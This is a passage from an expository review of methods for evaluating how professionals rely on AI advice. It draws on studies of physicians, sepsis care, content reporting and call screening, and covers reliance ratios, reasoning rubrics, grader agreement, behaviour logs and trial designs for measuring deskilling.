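The reliance loss is 4 ÷ 16, or 25%, and the discrimination loss is 10 ÷ 16, or 62.5%. The officer follows the tool too often, 70 times instead of 60, but most of the loss comes from following it on the wrong claims. A general warning to trust the tool less would address the smaller problem. Telling the officer that the tool does badly when a household has changed would be more useful.

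Even the rational officer would have a relative AI reliance of only 80% and a relative self-reliance of 70%, because some of the tool's errors can't be distinguished from its successes. These are more realistic ceilings than 100% for judging the real officer, who scores 77% and 40%.

Guo and colleagues re-analysed three published experiments. In one, Bansal and colleagues had given people AI advice on law-school admission questions and suspected that explanations made them rely on it too much. The re-analysis confirmed that people followed the AI too often, but this lowered their performance only slightly. Following it on the wrong questions lowered their performance much more. In Fogliato and colleagues' experiment, people predicted whether defendants would be re-arrested. The tool helped them improve on human judgement alone when they gave a probability, but hardly at all when they answered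 yes or no. The form of the answer can therefore affect how useful a tool appears.

The method needs good estimates of how often the AI and the person are right in each kind of case. These are hard to get when every case is different, as with free-text records. The paper's main calculations treat each recorded outcome as something a rational person could have known, which sets the benchmark too high and partly brings back the problem of the two loans. The researchers repeated the analysis with similar cases grouped and reached the same conclusions.

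### Doctors and persuasive citations

Few of these experiments involve professionals. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies that measured whether people relied on AI appropriately, and 20 of them had tested novices. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, August 2026) is therefore especially useful, because its participants were 46 physicians from 21 countries who worked in dermatology.

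The tool, CORA, searched guidelines and a textbook to answer each question, and cited the passages it used. Each physician first answered a multiple-choice question alone, then saw CORA's answer, rated whether each cited passage supported it, and kept or changed the original answer. Each physician answered 16 questions, for a total of 736 pairs of decisions. The researchers relied on CORA's own mistakes rather than planting errors, and did not warn physicians in the invitation to expect any.

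The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones. Relative AI reliance was 64.3% and relative self-reliance 64.6%, so they switched to right advice 64% of the time and to wrong advice 35% of the time. They distinguished right advice from wrong much better than participants in the hotel-review experiment did. Still, CORA was right in 87.5% of the decisions, calculated from the study's counts, so the physicians would have scored higher by accepting all of its advice.

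The ratios changed sharply with what the physicians thought of the citations.

| Physician's view of the cited passages | Adopted CORA's right answer | Kept own right answer when CORA was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| At least one supported CORA's answer | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 8 of 23 (34.8%) |
| None supported it | 17 of 50 (34.0%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

When a passage seemed to support a wrong answer, physicians gave up their own right answer in 15 of 23 cases. Chanda and colleagues regard this as the main safety risk and say average accuracy hides it.

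Strategy-grading makes the physicians' behaviour look more reasonable. CORA was right in 121 of the 144 disagreements in the first row, or 84%, so switching when a citation seemed to support its answer was a good policy. In the second row it was right in 50 of 75, and the physicians may have been too sceptical there. But unlike in the case of the identical loans, a physician who read closely enough had some chance of noticing when CORA was wrong, because no passage could have established a wrong answer. Fok and Weld argue that explanations improve decisions only when people can use them to check the answer. A quotation from a trusted source should allow that, but here it often only appeared to.

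The result about wrong advice rests on 48 decisions. The physicians rated the passages after seeing CORA's answer, so some may have found a passage supportive because the answer had already convinced them. No physician received the advice without citations, or reconsidered an answer without advice. The study therefore can't show that the citations caused the switches, or how much of the improvement came from thinking again.

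### Advice that people use in part

Asking professionals for a first judgement before they see the advice has drawbacks. Schoeffer and colleagues point out that many professionals never make a separate decision at that stage, and that people who have committed to an answer may cling to it. First judgements may also become less independent of the AI during a session, which makes later ones doubtful evidence of unassisted skill. In *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, von Felten, Schöning and colleagues (2025) asked 46 people without medical training to tell colds, influenza and dengue fever apart with an AI's help. The researchers noticed during the study that repeated contact with the AI could affect the estimates people made before seeing its next piece of advice.

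Participants also usually get no feedback. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), only students who received feedback adjusted how much they followed an assistant based on how accurate it had been. A single session may therefore underestimate professionals who learn from a tool's mistakes over months, if their job reveals those mistakes.

*Over-Relying on Reliance* (Sivaraman, Morrison and colleagues, 2025), a position paper on clinical AI, argues more broadly that evaluators depend too much on trust, reliance, acceptance and performance ("TRAP"). These measures suit a person who accepts or rejects a recommendation about exactly the task the AI performs. Clinicians often use AI advice in other ways. They may adopt one part of a treatment plan and change another, or use an explanation to justify a decision to a colleague. A wrong diagnosis from the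 AI may prompt them to order a test that helps the patient. Conversely, a tool that does well in an experiment may be useless on the ward if its advice arrives after the doctor has entered the order.

The same thing could happen in a child-protection office. A screener who is about to dismiss a report sees a high score, calls the child's school, learns that all is well, and still dismisses the report. A reliance measure would record only an override, although the score had led to a useful call. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) notes that chatbots' answers can be partly correct or a matter of opinion, which makes scoring even harder.

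### The sepsis experiment

Two of the researchers who wrote that critique later helped run an experiment that could detect partial use of advice. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, October 2026) studied decisions about patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Doctors have to decide how much intravenous fluid to give and whether to add vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. The AI found 100 similar past patients, compared death rates under different treatments, and recommended the treatment with the lowest rate.

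The researchers first tested the AI on the records of 6,928 patients. They estimated statistically that its recommendations were better overall than what the treating clinicians had done. This advantage disappeared in some kinds of complex case, such as patients with abnormal results in many organ systems. The researchers built their experiment around six complex cases, so the AI gave the doctors a good deal of poor advice and the researchers did not have to invent any.

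Each of 228 critical care physicians in the United States made decisions about four to six written cases and saw AI advice on all but one, chosen at random. One group saw a single recommended treatment, another saw two or three options to consider, and a third saw one to three to avoid. The researchers expected the last two formats to leave doctors more room to think for themselves. Five sepsis specialists, who did not see the AI's output, had already rated each of the 14 to 16 possible treatments in every case from 1 (most likely to harm the patient) to 7 (most likely to help). A choice counted as optimal if it had the highest rating for that case.

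| Advice shown | Optimal choices | Optimal choices if doctors had always followed the advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.1% | Not applicable |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| Options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

Doctors who saw one recommendation did significantly better than those who saw options to avoid. No format was significantly better than having no AI. The single recommendation came closest (p = 0.077), and its advantage was significant in a supplementary analysis that adjusted for the quality of the advice. The originally planned analysis, which compared ratings on the full seven-point scale, also favoured the single recommendation over options to avoid, though the difference was barely significant (p = 0.049).

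The gap between 56.3% and 31.8% shows that these doctors did not simply follow the AI, but it does not measure what the AI contributed. Doctors without advice chose an optimal treatment 47.1% of the time, so more than 15 of the 24.5 percentage points reflect doctors already being better than the AI at these cases. Seeing the recommendation may have added the remaining nine points, but that difference could be due to chance.

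To look for partial use, the researchers arranged the treatments on a grid with four options for fluid (none, up to a litre, more than a litre, or diuretics to remove fluid) and three for vasopressors (none, one, or several). Some cases also had conditional plans, such as giving fluid first and adding a vasopressor only if the patient did not respond. The researchers classed each decision as "Mentioned" if the AI had listed it, "Adjacent" if it matched a listed plan on one side of the grid and was one step away on the other, and "Other" if it was further away. For example, if the AI recommended up to a litre of fluid and no vasopressor, a doctor who gave that fluid with one vasopressor would be classed as "Adjacent", whereas a measure of acceptance would count the doctor as having rejected the advice.

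When doctors saw a single AI recommendation, they chose its exact plan in 26.8% of decisions, compared with 8.0% among doctors who had not seen it. The increase was about as large for poor advice as for good, which suggests some unwarranted reliance. The overall share of choices adjacent to the AI's plan was almost unchanged, at 33.2% compared with 33.3%, because two opposite changes offset each other. Adjacent choices fell from 48.7% to 21.3% when the advice was good and rose from 25.5% to 38.8% when it was poor. The rise was not significant by itself, but the difference between the two changes was. When the advice was poor, adjacent plans were also far more likely to be optimal than plans further away.

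Sivaraman and colleagues conclude that doctors adapted weak recommendations into better plans. One participant wrote that the AI "made me spend more time thinking about the patient". The other formats worked less well. When doctors saw a list of options to consider, they moved towards the listed plans whether these were good or poor. When a list of options to avoid included a good treatment, the share of doctors choosing that treatment fell from 15.5% to 4.1%.

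Adaptation is a plausible explanation, but the grid does not establish it. The doctors gave no first judgement in the cases with advice, so the researchers could only compare groups, not see whether any individual doctor changed their mind. A third of the doctors without advice also chose adjacent plans. The researchers added this analysis after collecting the data, and the experiment used only six cases. The participants were mostly academic specialists who had agreed to join a study about AI, and the ratings were expert opinions about written cases, not patient outcomes.

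### Which measures survive

Questionnaires about trust are the weakest measure. Reliance is a behavior, and as Schemmer and colleagues observe, a customer may distrust a bank adviser and still decide that following the advice is best. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people's reported reliance on an AI system accounted for only about 18% of the variation in how often they followed its advice. High trust also isn't necessarily good. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) found that trust in a chatbot improved people's accuracy when its answers were correct and reduced it when they were wrong.

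Acceptance and override rates are easy to collect, and a sudden fall in overrides may be worth investigating, but these rates cannot show whether people relied on the right advice. Evaluators still need to measure final performance. It is more informative when they also report how people perform without the tool and what the result would be if they always followed it, as the sepsis researchers did.

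Testing people with wrong advice holds up well against the criticism because it reveals differences that average accuracy hides. In *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots* (2025), community health workers judged advice on clear-cut cases. With one version of the chatbot, they trusted 90.5% of the correct advice and only 9.1% of the incorrect advice, but with another they trusted both at nearly the same rate. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), people overrode wrong advice in 40.0% of trials without explanations and 37.7% with them, so the explanations did not help them catch errors.

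The two ratios remain sound for decisions with a few options and an answer that someone could have worked out at the time. Some allocation work fits this description. *Due Process on Hold* (2026), for instance, mentions a randomised trial in which chatbots helped benefits caseworkers answer factual questions when the chatbots were accurate. Evaluators should publish the counts behind both ratios, because wrong advice that contradicts a right first judgement can be rare even in a large study. Guo and colleagues' rational decision-maker is a fairer comparison for predictions such as re-arrest or a child's removal from home, where much of the outcome is unknowable.

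Treatment plans with several parts need a measure of how far the doctor's plan is from the advice, like the sepsis grid, and preferably a record of the doctor's judgement before seeing the advice. The doctor would write a plan, see the advice and revise the plan, and specialists who did not know which version came first would rate both. The evaluator could then see whether the doctor moved towards the advice and whether the revision improved the plan. This method would still miss the advice's effect on the screener who rang the school and then dismissed the report as planned, because the advice changed what the screener found out but not the decision.

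## How can the reasoning behind a decision be observed and scored?

The screener's call to the school did not change the decision, but it would appear in the screener's written reasons and in the phone log, and a colleague at the next desk would have heard it. Researchers who study AI advice use similar evidence. They score what people write about their reasoning, record what people do while they work, and watch teams decide together.

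### A grid for diagnoses

In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) scored physicians' reasoning as well as their final diagnoses, whereas most evaluations of diagnostic software check only whether the doctor named the right disease. In an exercise adapted from structured reflection, physicians listed three possible diagnoses for each case, with the findings that supported and opposed each one. They then named the most likely diagnosis and up to three next steps, such as tests.

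Graders give each plausible diagnosis up to one point. They give the supporting findings two points if completely correct, one if partly correct, and none if wrong or missing, and they score the opposing findings the same way. The final diagnosis gets two points if it is the best answer and one if it is plausible or not specific enough.

Here is an invented case. A 58-year-old smoker with high blood pressure has sudden breathlessness and a sharp chest pain that worsens when she breathes in. She took a long flight four days ago, her left calf is swollen and her heart is racing. She has no fever. Her oxygen level and chest X-ray are normal, and neither the heart tracing nor a blood test shows any sign of a heart attack. The right answer is a blood clot in the lung. A doctor fills in the grid like this, with points in brackets:

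| Diagnosis considered | Findings for | Findings against | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clot in the lung (1) | Long flight, swollen calf, racing heart (2) | Nothing written, though her oxygen level is normal (0) | 3 of 5 |
| Pneumonia (1) | Breathlessness, pain on breathing in (2) | No fever, clear X-ray (2) | 5 of 5 |
| Heart attack (1) | Chest pain, but not her smoking or blood pressure (1) | Heart tracing, but not the blood test (1) | 3 of 5 |

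The doctor correctly names the clot as the most likely diagnosis (2 of 2). As a next step, the doctor asks for "a chest scan" without specifying the kind that shows clots (1 of 2, if graders mark the next steps together). The total is 14 out of 19, or 74%.

A colleague who wrote only "clot in the lung" and ordered the right scan would have made the same diagnosis and scored 5 out of 19. If the first doctor had written the same grid but chosen pneumonia at the end, the score would have dropped by only one point, because pneumonia is plausible. The grid therefore separates reasoning from results. But an expert who recognises the clot at once and sees no need to write about pneumonia also gets a low score.

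In the trial, held in late 2023, 50 physicians had an hour to work through up to six cases based on real patients. Half could use GPT-4, then one of the strongest language models, as well as their usual references. The other half had only the references. Graders did not know who had used GPT-4. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, and the estimated difference of 2 percentage points could easily be due to chance (95% confidence interval −4 to 8). GPT-4 working alone, with instructions that the researchers had refined, scored 92%.

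GPT-4 is now long out of date, so these numbers are not a guide to current tools. The method is still useful, but in this trial it revealed little that a simpler measure would have missed, because the two groups also showed no reliable difference in how often they got the final diagnosis right.

### Points for writing more

Treatment decisions are harder to score because several plans may be reasonable. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, give the example of a two-centimetre lung lump found by chance on a hospital patient's scan. An immediate biopsy may be best for someone unlikely to come back. A patient who fears an invasive procedure might have another kind of scan first, and doctors might only monitor the lump in someone with a short life expectancy.

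For each of five such cases, a panel of five people, including specialists and generalists, agreed on a list of answers that deserved credit. The researchers then gave the cases to 92 physicians, half of whom could use GPT-4. The physicians with GPT-4 averaged 43.0% and those without it averaged 35.7%, a difference of 6.5 percentage points after statistical adjustment. Those with GPT-4 also took about 119 seconds longer per case. The lists were meant to be exhaustive and nobody needed to give every answer, so a score of 43% is not a failure.

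The researchers accept that the physicians with GPT-4 may have scored higher simply because their answers were longer. Graders gave points for good answers but didn't deduct any for bad ones. Suppose an answer can earn up to 20 points, one for each sound suggestion. One doctor makes six suggestions, all sound, and scores 30%. Another makes eight sound suggestions and four that would harm the patient, and scores 40%. If graders deducted a point for each harmful suggestion, the second doctor would score 20%. Evaluators could also limit the length of answers or compare only answers of similar length.

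The scores also cannot be used to distinguish physicians' own reasoning from copying, because a considered answer and a copied one earn the same points. GPT-4 alone scored 43.7%, almost the same as the physicians who used it. We would expect this if many of them had passed on its answers, but it does not prove that they did. The researchers suggest instead that consulting GPT-4 may have worked as a "time out" in which physicians thought more about the patient's circumstances.

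### Whether graders agree

A score is not much use if it depends on who marks the answer. Researchers often report Cohen's kappa (κ), which corrects for the agreement that graders would reach by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two graders each judge 70 of 100 answers adequate and 30 inadequate. If they marked at random at those rates, they would agree on about 58 answers (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58). If they actually agree on 80, κ is (0.80 − 0.58) ÷ (1 − 0.58), or 0.52. For scales with several levels, a weighted version of κ counts close grades as partial agreement.

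Agreement between graders (κ) was 0.66 in the diagnostic trial. In the management trial it was 0.80 overall, ranging from 0.58 to 0.90 across cases. These figures are respectable, but the graders were physicians who had practised on pilot answers and helped refine the marking scheme. A hospital that gave the same scheme to busy supervisors would probably get less agreement.

Agha, Jalil and colleagues (2026), in *Process-Oriented, Behaviorally Anchored Assessment of Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, say that researchers keep inventing a new rubric for each study, which makes the results hard to compare. There are exceptions, such as *From Tool to Teammate*, a randomised trial of physicians working with a customised GPT-4, which used structured reflection. Agha and colleagues are adapting REACT, a scale for urgent care that describes the behaviour a rater should see at each level.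 When seven clinician-educators used the original scale on 41 simulated scenarios, agreement between raters was only κ = 0.56, so clear descriptions do not guarantee close agreement.

Medical teachers also use a much shorter test, in which a student summarises a patient in a sentence or two. *Test-Retest Reliability of Large Language Models and Their Concordance With Human Experts* (Stadler, Bucichowski and colleagues, 2026) contrasts two summaries of the same man. The weak one describes a man who came to the emergency department after several episodes of chest pain in two hours. The better one describes a 62-year-old man with risk factors for heart disease and sudden pressure behind the breastbone that spreads to his left arm and eases with rest.

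An established rubric by Smith and colleagues, which Stadler and colleagues used in a slightly extended form, gives 0, 1 or 2 for each of the following:

- precise descriptive terms, such as "acute" or "radiating";
- turning the patient's details into medical concepts;
- narrowing the range of possible diagnoses;
- overall quality.

The rubric gives a further 0 or 1 for getting the facts right and for identifying the patient. A summary is quick to mark this way and shows whether a student can tell which facts matter. But a chatbot can write one in seconds, so the rubric measures the student's own reasoning only if the student works without a chatbot.

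Stadler and colleagues tested whether language models could mark 122 student summaries that two experts had already scored. Four models scored each summary five times under each of four sets of instructions. The best combination, Mistral Large with three worked examples and a request to reason step by step, gave exactly the same mark as the experts 77% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4 gave almost identical marks each time it scored the same summary, but matched the experts at most 71% of the time, so a consistent grader is not necessarily accurate. The models were usually better at judging whether the facts were right than at judging subtler qualities, such as whether the student had turned details into concepts. All four models predate 2026, and current ones may do better.

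Without a good marking scheme and examples, AI marking can be much worse. In *The Validity of Generative Artificial Intelligence in Evaluating Medical Students*, ChatGPT-4 gave students a median of 5 out of 6 for clinical reasoning, and physicians gave them a median of 4. The two sets of marks barely agreed, with an intraclass correlation of 0.033 (1 would mean perfect agreement).

Using a language model to grade answers that people wrote with a language model's help risks biased scores. Agha and colleagues cite evidence that AI judges favor clinical plans written by AI, and that a model's bias toward its own family of models shifted scores on one medical benchmark by as much as 10 points. An AI judge could give assisted doctors higher scores for reasoning only because they write more like the judge. In their own study, which has not yet produced results, no model will judge its own family.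 They also require the AI judge's scores to agree closely with human graders' scores, not just correlate with them, because a judge that scored every answer two points too high would still correlate perfectly.

### More accurate choices, no better reasons

We may learn little about a decision from scores for the written reasons, even if the scores are reliable. *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues, 2026) studied people reporting illegal posts to a social media platform. Under the European Union's Digital Services Act, such reports must explain why the post is illegal. The researchers recruited 450 people in Germany online, so the participants were ordinary users rather than lawyers or moderators. Each saw twelve posts, two of which were illegal, and had to choose the legal provision that each illegal post broke and explain the choice.

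A third of the participants had no AI. Another third saw a single recommended provision with a short rationale. The rest saw arguments for and against several provisions. In both AI groups, the advice was right for one of the illegal posts and wrong for the other.

| | Single recommendation | Arguments for and against |
|---|---|---|
| Correct choices when the AI was right | 86.7% | 82.0% |
| Correct choices when the AI was wrong | 46.0% | 74.0% |
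| Median time when the AI was right | 204 seconds | 236 seconds |

Arguments for and against helped people a great deal when the AI was wrong, and the small difference when it was right could be due to chance. Two trained coders also rated each written explanation from 1 to 5 on the legal elements it covered, its treatment of proportionality, its depth and its overall quality, but none of these ratings differed reliably between the three groups. The results therefore do not support the suggestion in the paper's abstract that a single recommendation can make people's reasons worse than having no AI.

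The ratings also did not reliably fall when the AI was wrong. Among people who saw a single recommendation, the share of correct choices dropped from 86.7% to 46.0%, but the coders rated their explanations about as highly as before. Many people seem to have written respectable reasons for choosing the wrong provision. An evaluator who read only the explanations would have missed both the harm from wrong advice and the benefit of the better design.

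One possible reason is that the form asked everyone to mark the relevant legal elements and quote evidence from the post, which may have brought all the explanations up to a similar standard. Another is that participants chose a provision first and explained their choice afterwards, as Wildeman's caseworkers may have done.

Evaluators can test whether a stated reason mattered to a decision. Suppose a screener writes that they dismissed a case because the school gave a good report. The evaluator can later give the screener a matching test case in which the school's report raises concerns. If the screener dismisses that case too, the school's report was probably not decisive.

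### Thinking aloud

Researchers can also record reasoning as it happens. In *Intelligent Reasoning Cues*, 25 physicians training in intensive care talked through four complex sepsis cases, three with AI information and one without. The researchers tested eight kinds of information, which the AI drew from the records of similar past patients.

| What the physician saw | An effect that the researchers observed |
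|---|---|
| Features the patient shared with similar patients | None |
| Features that were unusual for such patients | Physicians looked for evidence to resolve contradictory signs |
| A risk score | A middling score encouraged them to gather more information |
| A difference in risk between treatment plans | It helped them choose between plans they already had in mind |
| How often other clinicians had chosen a plan | They doubted their own plan if few others had chosen it |
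| Whether most clinicians had chosen the same plan | If not, some felt free to choose any of several reasonable plans |
| A mention of a plan | They considered a treatment they might have overlooked |
| A recommended plan | They accepted it, adapted it, or explained why they rejected it |

At least two researchers marked every hypothesis, uncertainty and plan in each transcript, along with any AI information that had clearly influenced these thoughts. They settled disagreements by discussion, then sorted the 544 coded thoughts into eleven patterns of influence.

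The clearest example involved a man in his seventies who needed more and more oxygen, possibly because he had too much fluid in his body. Of the 19 physicians who saw an AI display mentioning diuretics, which remove fluid, twelve considered using them and nine of those twelve prescribed them. Of the six physicians who saw no AI information, only one considered diuretics. The difference is large, but with so few physicians, chance could still explain it (an exact test gives p = 0.07). A measure of agreement with a recommendation might have missed this difference, because most of these displays didn't recommend a treatment outright.

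The transcripts also help to interpret the sepsis experiment, whose researchers had to infer from final choices that doctors were adapting the AI's plans. In the transcripts, physicians described doing so. When the AI suggested adding a second vasopressor straight away, one physician planned to give fluid first and add the drug only if the patient did not respond.

The transcripts do not show whether the AI improved treatment. Nobody scored the final plans, so we do not know whether diuretics would have helped the nine patients. The method also depends on people knowing what influenced them. When a physician agreed with the AI but denied that it had affected the decision, the researchers did not count the AI as an influence. They had also asked participants to explain their thinking as if to trainees, so they may have heard tidier reasoning than usual.

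Thinking aloud also puts experts at a disadvantage, because they often recognise a problem before they can explain it. In these sessions, physicians formed most first impressions automatically and rarely compared several workable plans. Sánchez (2026) writes in *Augmentation or erosion?* that expertise consists in moving between quick recognition and deliberate checking. Sánchez also reports that gaps in knowledge contribute to diagnostic failures about as much as cognitive biases do, and that the evidence does not support the idea that slower thinking would prevent most errors. Evaluators should therefore not mark experts down for saying little about an ordinary case. A fairer test would include a case with an unusual detail, such as the old stomach bleed, and check whether they notice it.

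### Clicks, edits and pauses

Few hospitals could ask doctors to talk through every decision, but their computers already record much of what doctors do. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, looked for signs of overreliance in such records. They asked 77 people, recruited from two universities, to rank survival equipment, summarise a scientific article and plan a trip to Copenhagen with a chatbot's help. The researchers had planted errors in the chatbot's answers, including 11 in the article task and 20 in the travel task. The more of these errors ended up in a person's work, the higher that person's overreliance score. (For the ranking task, the score was how much worse the person did with the chatbot than without it.)

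A browser extension recorded clicks, scrolling, typing, copying, pasting and pauses. The researchers cut the recordings into segments of 10 to 60 seconds, grouped similar segments with software, and checked whether each group came mostly from people with high or low scores for overreliance on the chatbot. In the travel task, people with high scores typically copied and pasted five or six times a minute, often whole paragraphs, without editing them. People with low scores pasted one to three times and sometimes edited the text afterwards. They were also more likely to spend time reading the task at the beginning.

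Pauses were harder to interpret. In the ranking task, some people with high scores paused for a long time, asked the chatbot a question, and still accepted its wrong answer. A score based only on pause length would have counted their hesitation as care.

The extra 119 seconds per case in the management trial are similarly ambiguous. Goh and colleagues think the time may have gone into better decisions. Barone, Selvaggi and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care*, point out that it could equally reflect the burden of checking GPT-4's output. They also describe an analysis of physicians' chat logs that distinguished between pasting in the whole case, copying parts of it, writing a summary and typing short searches. None of these habits was associated with higher scores, so a style of use that looks thoughtful may not be better.

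Logs are more informative when they show what someone did with the time. A hospital could search its records system for cases like our earlier example of a doctor who clicked "accept" without opening the chart, and a county could check whether a screener had called the caller back before dismissing a report. Neither record would be conclusive. The doctor may have read the chart that morning or learned about the old bleed from the patient. If managers reward opened charts, doctors will open more charts, whether or not they read them. Liu and colleagues' participants were mostly young people doing unfamiliar tasks, so their habits may not carry over to professionals.

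### When good advice ends the search

Records of what people look up also matter because accurate advice can lead a perfectly rational person to make worse decisions by removing their reason to look for more evidence. *Does AI Help or Harm?* (Chen, Lin and Huang, 2026) describes this effect with a mathematical model.

In their example, a doctor must decide whether to treat a patient. Treatment is worth 3 points if the patient is severely ill and 1 point if the patient is at low risk, but it costs 3 points if the patient has a condition that makes it harmful. Not treating is worth nothing either way. The doctor can order tests first, and they cost more the more they reduce the doctor's uncertainty. The doctor chooses whatever gives the best result after subtracting the cost of testing. Then an AI arrives that identifies every severely ill patient without error, but says nothing about the others.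 For 1,000 patients, the model works out like this:

| Type of patient | Number | Value of treating each | Treated without AI | Treated with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severely ill | 100 | 3 | 86 | 100 |
| Low risk | 300 | 1 | 133 | 0 |
| Treatment harmful | 600 | −3 | 9 | 0 |
| Total value of decisions | | | 364 | 300 |

With the AI, the doctor treats every severely ill patient and harms nobody. But the total value of the decisions falls by 17.6%, because the doctor no longer finds the low-risk patients who would have benefited a little. Before the AI, the doctor ordered tests mainly to avoid missing severe illness, and those tests also identified many of these patients.

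Once the AI has ruled out severe illness, a third of the remaining patients are at low risk and treatment would harm the other two-thirds. A perfect test would let the doctor treat the right third, which is worth 0.33 points per patient. The model measures uncertainty by entropy, so the test would cost

−(⅓ × ln ⅓ + ⅔ × ln ⅔) = 0.64 points.

The test costs more than it is worth, and so do weaker, cheaper tests. The doctor stops testing and treats none of these patients.

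Whether this counts as harm depends on whose costs we include. After subtracting the cost of testing, the doctor is much better off with the AI, with a total of 300 points instead of 120. Chen and colleagues leave these costs out when they judge the decisions, because the decision-maker often bears them privately and an evaluator cannot easily see them. That is reasonable if a test takes a few minutes of a professional's attention, but less so if it is expensive or painful.

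In the model, the loss cannot happen when there are only two possibilities, such as a claimant who is either eligible or not. With three or more, making the advice more informative can first lower the value of decisions and then raise it. The same could happen with a call screener who must judge whether a family is dangerous, needs help with housing, or has no serious problem. The screener's calls to rule out danger will also uncover some housing problems. If a score reliably rules out danger, the screener has less reason to call, and the county may never learn that a family needs help.

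Chen and colleagues did not test this theory on real people. It assumes that the doctor knows exactly how reliable the AI is and chooses tests perfectly. They recommend that evaluators log follow-up tests, searches and checks of the record as well as final choices. A fall in testing would not necessarily be bad, since some tests are a waste of time. To find out whether the skipped tests matter, a hospital could carry out the usual tests anyway for a random sample of patients and see what doctors would have missed.

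### Watching a team decide

In cancer care, surgeons, oncologists, radiologists, pathologists and nurses often meet to agree on a plan for each patient. Observers can rate these meetings using the Metric for the Observation of Decision-Making (MDT-MODe). For each patient discussed, an observer gives marks from 1 to 5 for the quality of the information the team hears, including the patient's history, scans, test results, other illnesses, social circumstances and wishes. The observer also rates how well the chair and each professional group contribute.

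Suppose a team discusses a woman with lung cancer. The radiologist explains her scans clearly and the surgeon gives a full history, so the observer gives both kinds of information high marks. The specialist nurse knows that the patient would rather avoid chemotherapy, but the chair moves on before the nurse can speak, and nobody else mentions it. The observer gives low marks for the patient's wishes and for nursing input, even if the team agrees on a treatment that every guideline recommends. An evaluator who looked only at her survival, or only at whether the plan followed the guidelines, would miss this failure.

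It is unclear whether anyone has used MDT-MODe to evaluate meetings where a team has AI advice. Anyone who did would probably need to adapt it. If software prepared an excellent summary of each case, the marks for information would rise even if nobody had checked the summary. The marks for contributions might fall simply because people had less to read out. Observers could add a question about whether anyone compared the software's output with the scans or the patient's notes.

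Scoring people's contributions to a meeting can also reward talking more, just as a rubric can give a longer answer more points. A team that has worked together for years may settle an ordinary case in two sentences, and could score low for saying so little. People may also behave better when they are being watched, so a few observed meetings could give too favourable a picture.

Observers can still learn things that a written test would miss. Before designing the AI displays in *Intelligent Reasoning Cues*, researchers joined six intensive care teams on their morning rounds, taking notes and interviewing clinicians rather than using a scale. They learned that doctors who are unsure often give a small treatment and see what happens. One clinician said, "response to treatment is diagnostic information". An observer who stayed on the ward would see a doctor give fluid, come back to check the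 patient's blood pressure, and decide again, but a grid that the doctor filled in once would show only the first decision, which would look hasty.

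## Do professionals keep their skill when the tool is taken away?

A hospital can use grids, logs and observers to find out how its doctors reason while using a tool. To find out how well they would do without it, an evaluator has to switch the tool off and find something to compare the results with.

Comparing professionals' unassisted accuracy with their accuracy before they had the tool doesn't isolate the tool's effect on their skill. A doctor who has used a tool for a year has also gained a year's experience, and the patients may have changed too. If the doctor's unassisted accuracy is the same as a year ago, the tool may have done no harm, or it may have cancelled out a year of learning.

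### Four effects of the same tool

Wang and Baiocchi (2026) avoid this problem in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* by comparing people with different histories at the same time. Suppose a hospital randomly divides similar doctors into four groups and measures everyone's accuracy in the same month.

| History of the group | Accuracy this month |
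|---|---|
| Has never had the tool | 80% |
| Is using the tool for the first time | 88% |
| Has used the tool all along | 85% |
| Used the tool all along, but has just lost it | 74% |

Each of Wang and Baiocchi's four effects is the difference between two of these groups.

| Effect | Comparison | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Global (τ) | Used all along, minus never had it | 85 − 80 = +5 points |
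| Immediate (δ) | First use, minus never had it | 88 − 80 = +8 points |
| Habituation (Δ) | Used all along, minus first use | 85 − 88 = −3 points |
| Skilling (λ) | Just lost it, minus never had it | 74 − 80 = −6 points |

The global effect is the sum of the immediate and habituation effects (τ = δ + Δ). These three effects do not determine the skilling effect, so a tool that adds 5 points could leave its users' own skill better, worse or unchanged. A negative skilling effect means that people perform worse without the tool than they would have if they had never used it, though they may still be better than they were a year ago.

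When an immediate gain shrinks with use, as it does here, doctors may have begun to accept the tool's mistakes, or grown tired of it and started to ignore good advice. Wang and Baiocchi suggest interviewing people to find out which. The effects can also help explain a decline over time. Suppose the tool added 10 points in its first month and adds only 5 now, but a first-time user would now gain 8. Then 2 of the 5 lost points have nothing to do with repeated use, perhaps because doctors without the tool have improved with experience, and the other 3 are due to habituation.

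### A trial that takes the tool away

If half the doctors in a trial always have the tool and the other half never do, researchers can estimate only the global effect. In the example, they would report a gain of 5 points and miss the loss of 6.

Other trials randomise cases, so each doctor has the tool for some patients and not others. Wang and Baiocchi prove that this design gives a biased estimate of the global effect if results steadily rise or fall with exposure to the tool. In an extreme version of the example, researchers would compare 85% with 74% and credit the tool with an 11-point gain, but the gap would be that large because using the tool had made the doctors' unassisted work worse. The error would probably be smaller in a real trial, because these doctors would still handle some cases without the tool.

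Wang and Baiocchi propose a "stepped double wedge" trial. In an ordinary stepped wedge trial, people start using a tool at different times, chosen at random. The double version adds people who begin with the tool and lose it at different times, as well as some who always have it and some who never do. In the fourth month of a five-month trial, the comparisons would look like this:

| Group needed in month 4 | Who belongs to it |
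|---|---|
| Has never had the tool | People who never get it, and people who will start in month 5 |
| First use | People who start in month 4 |
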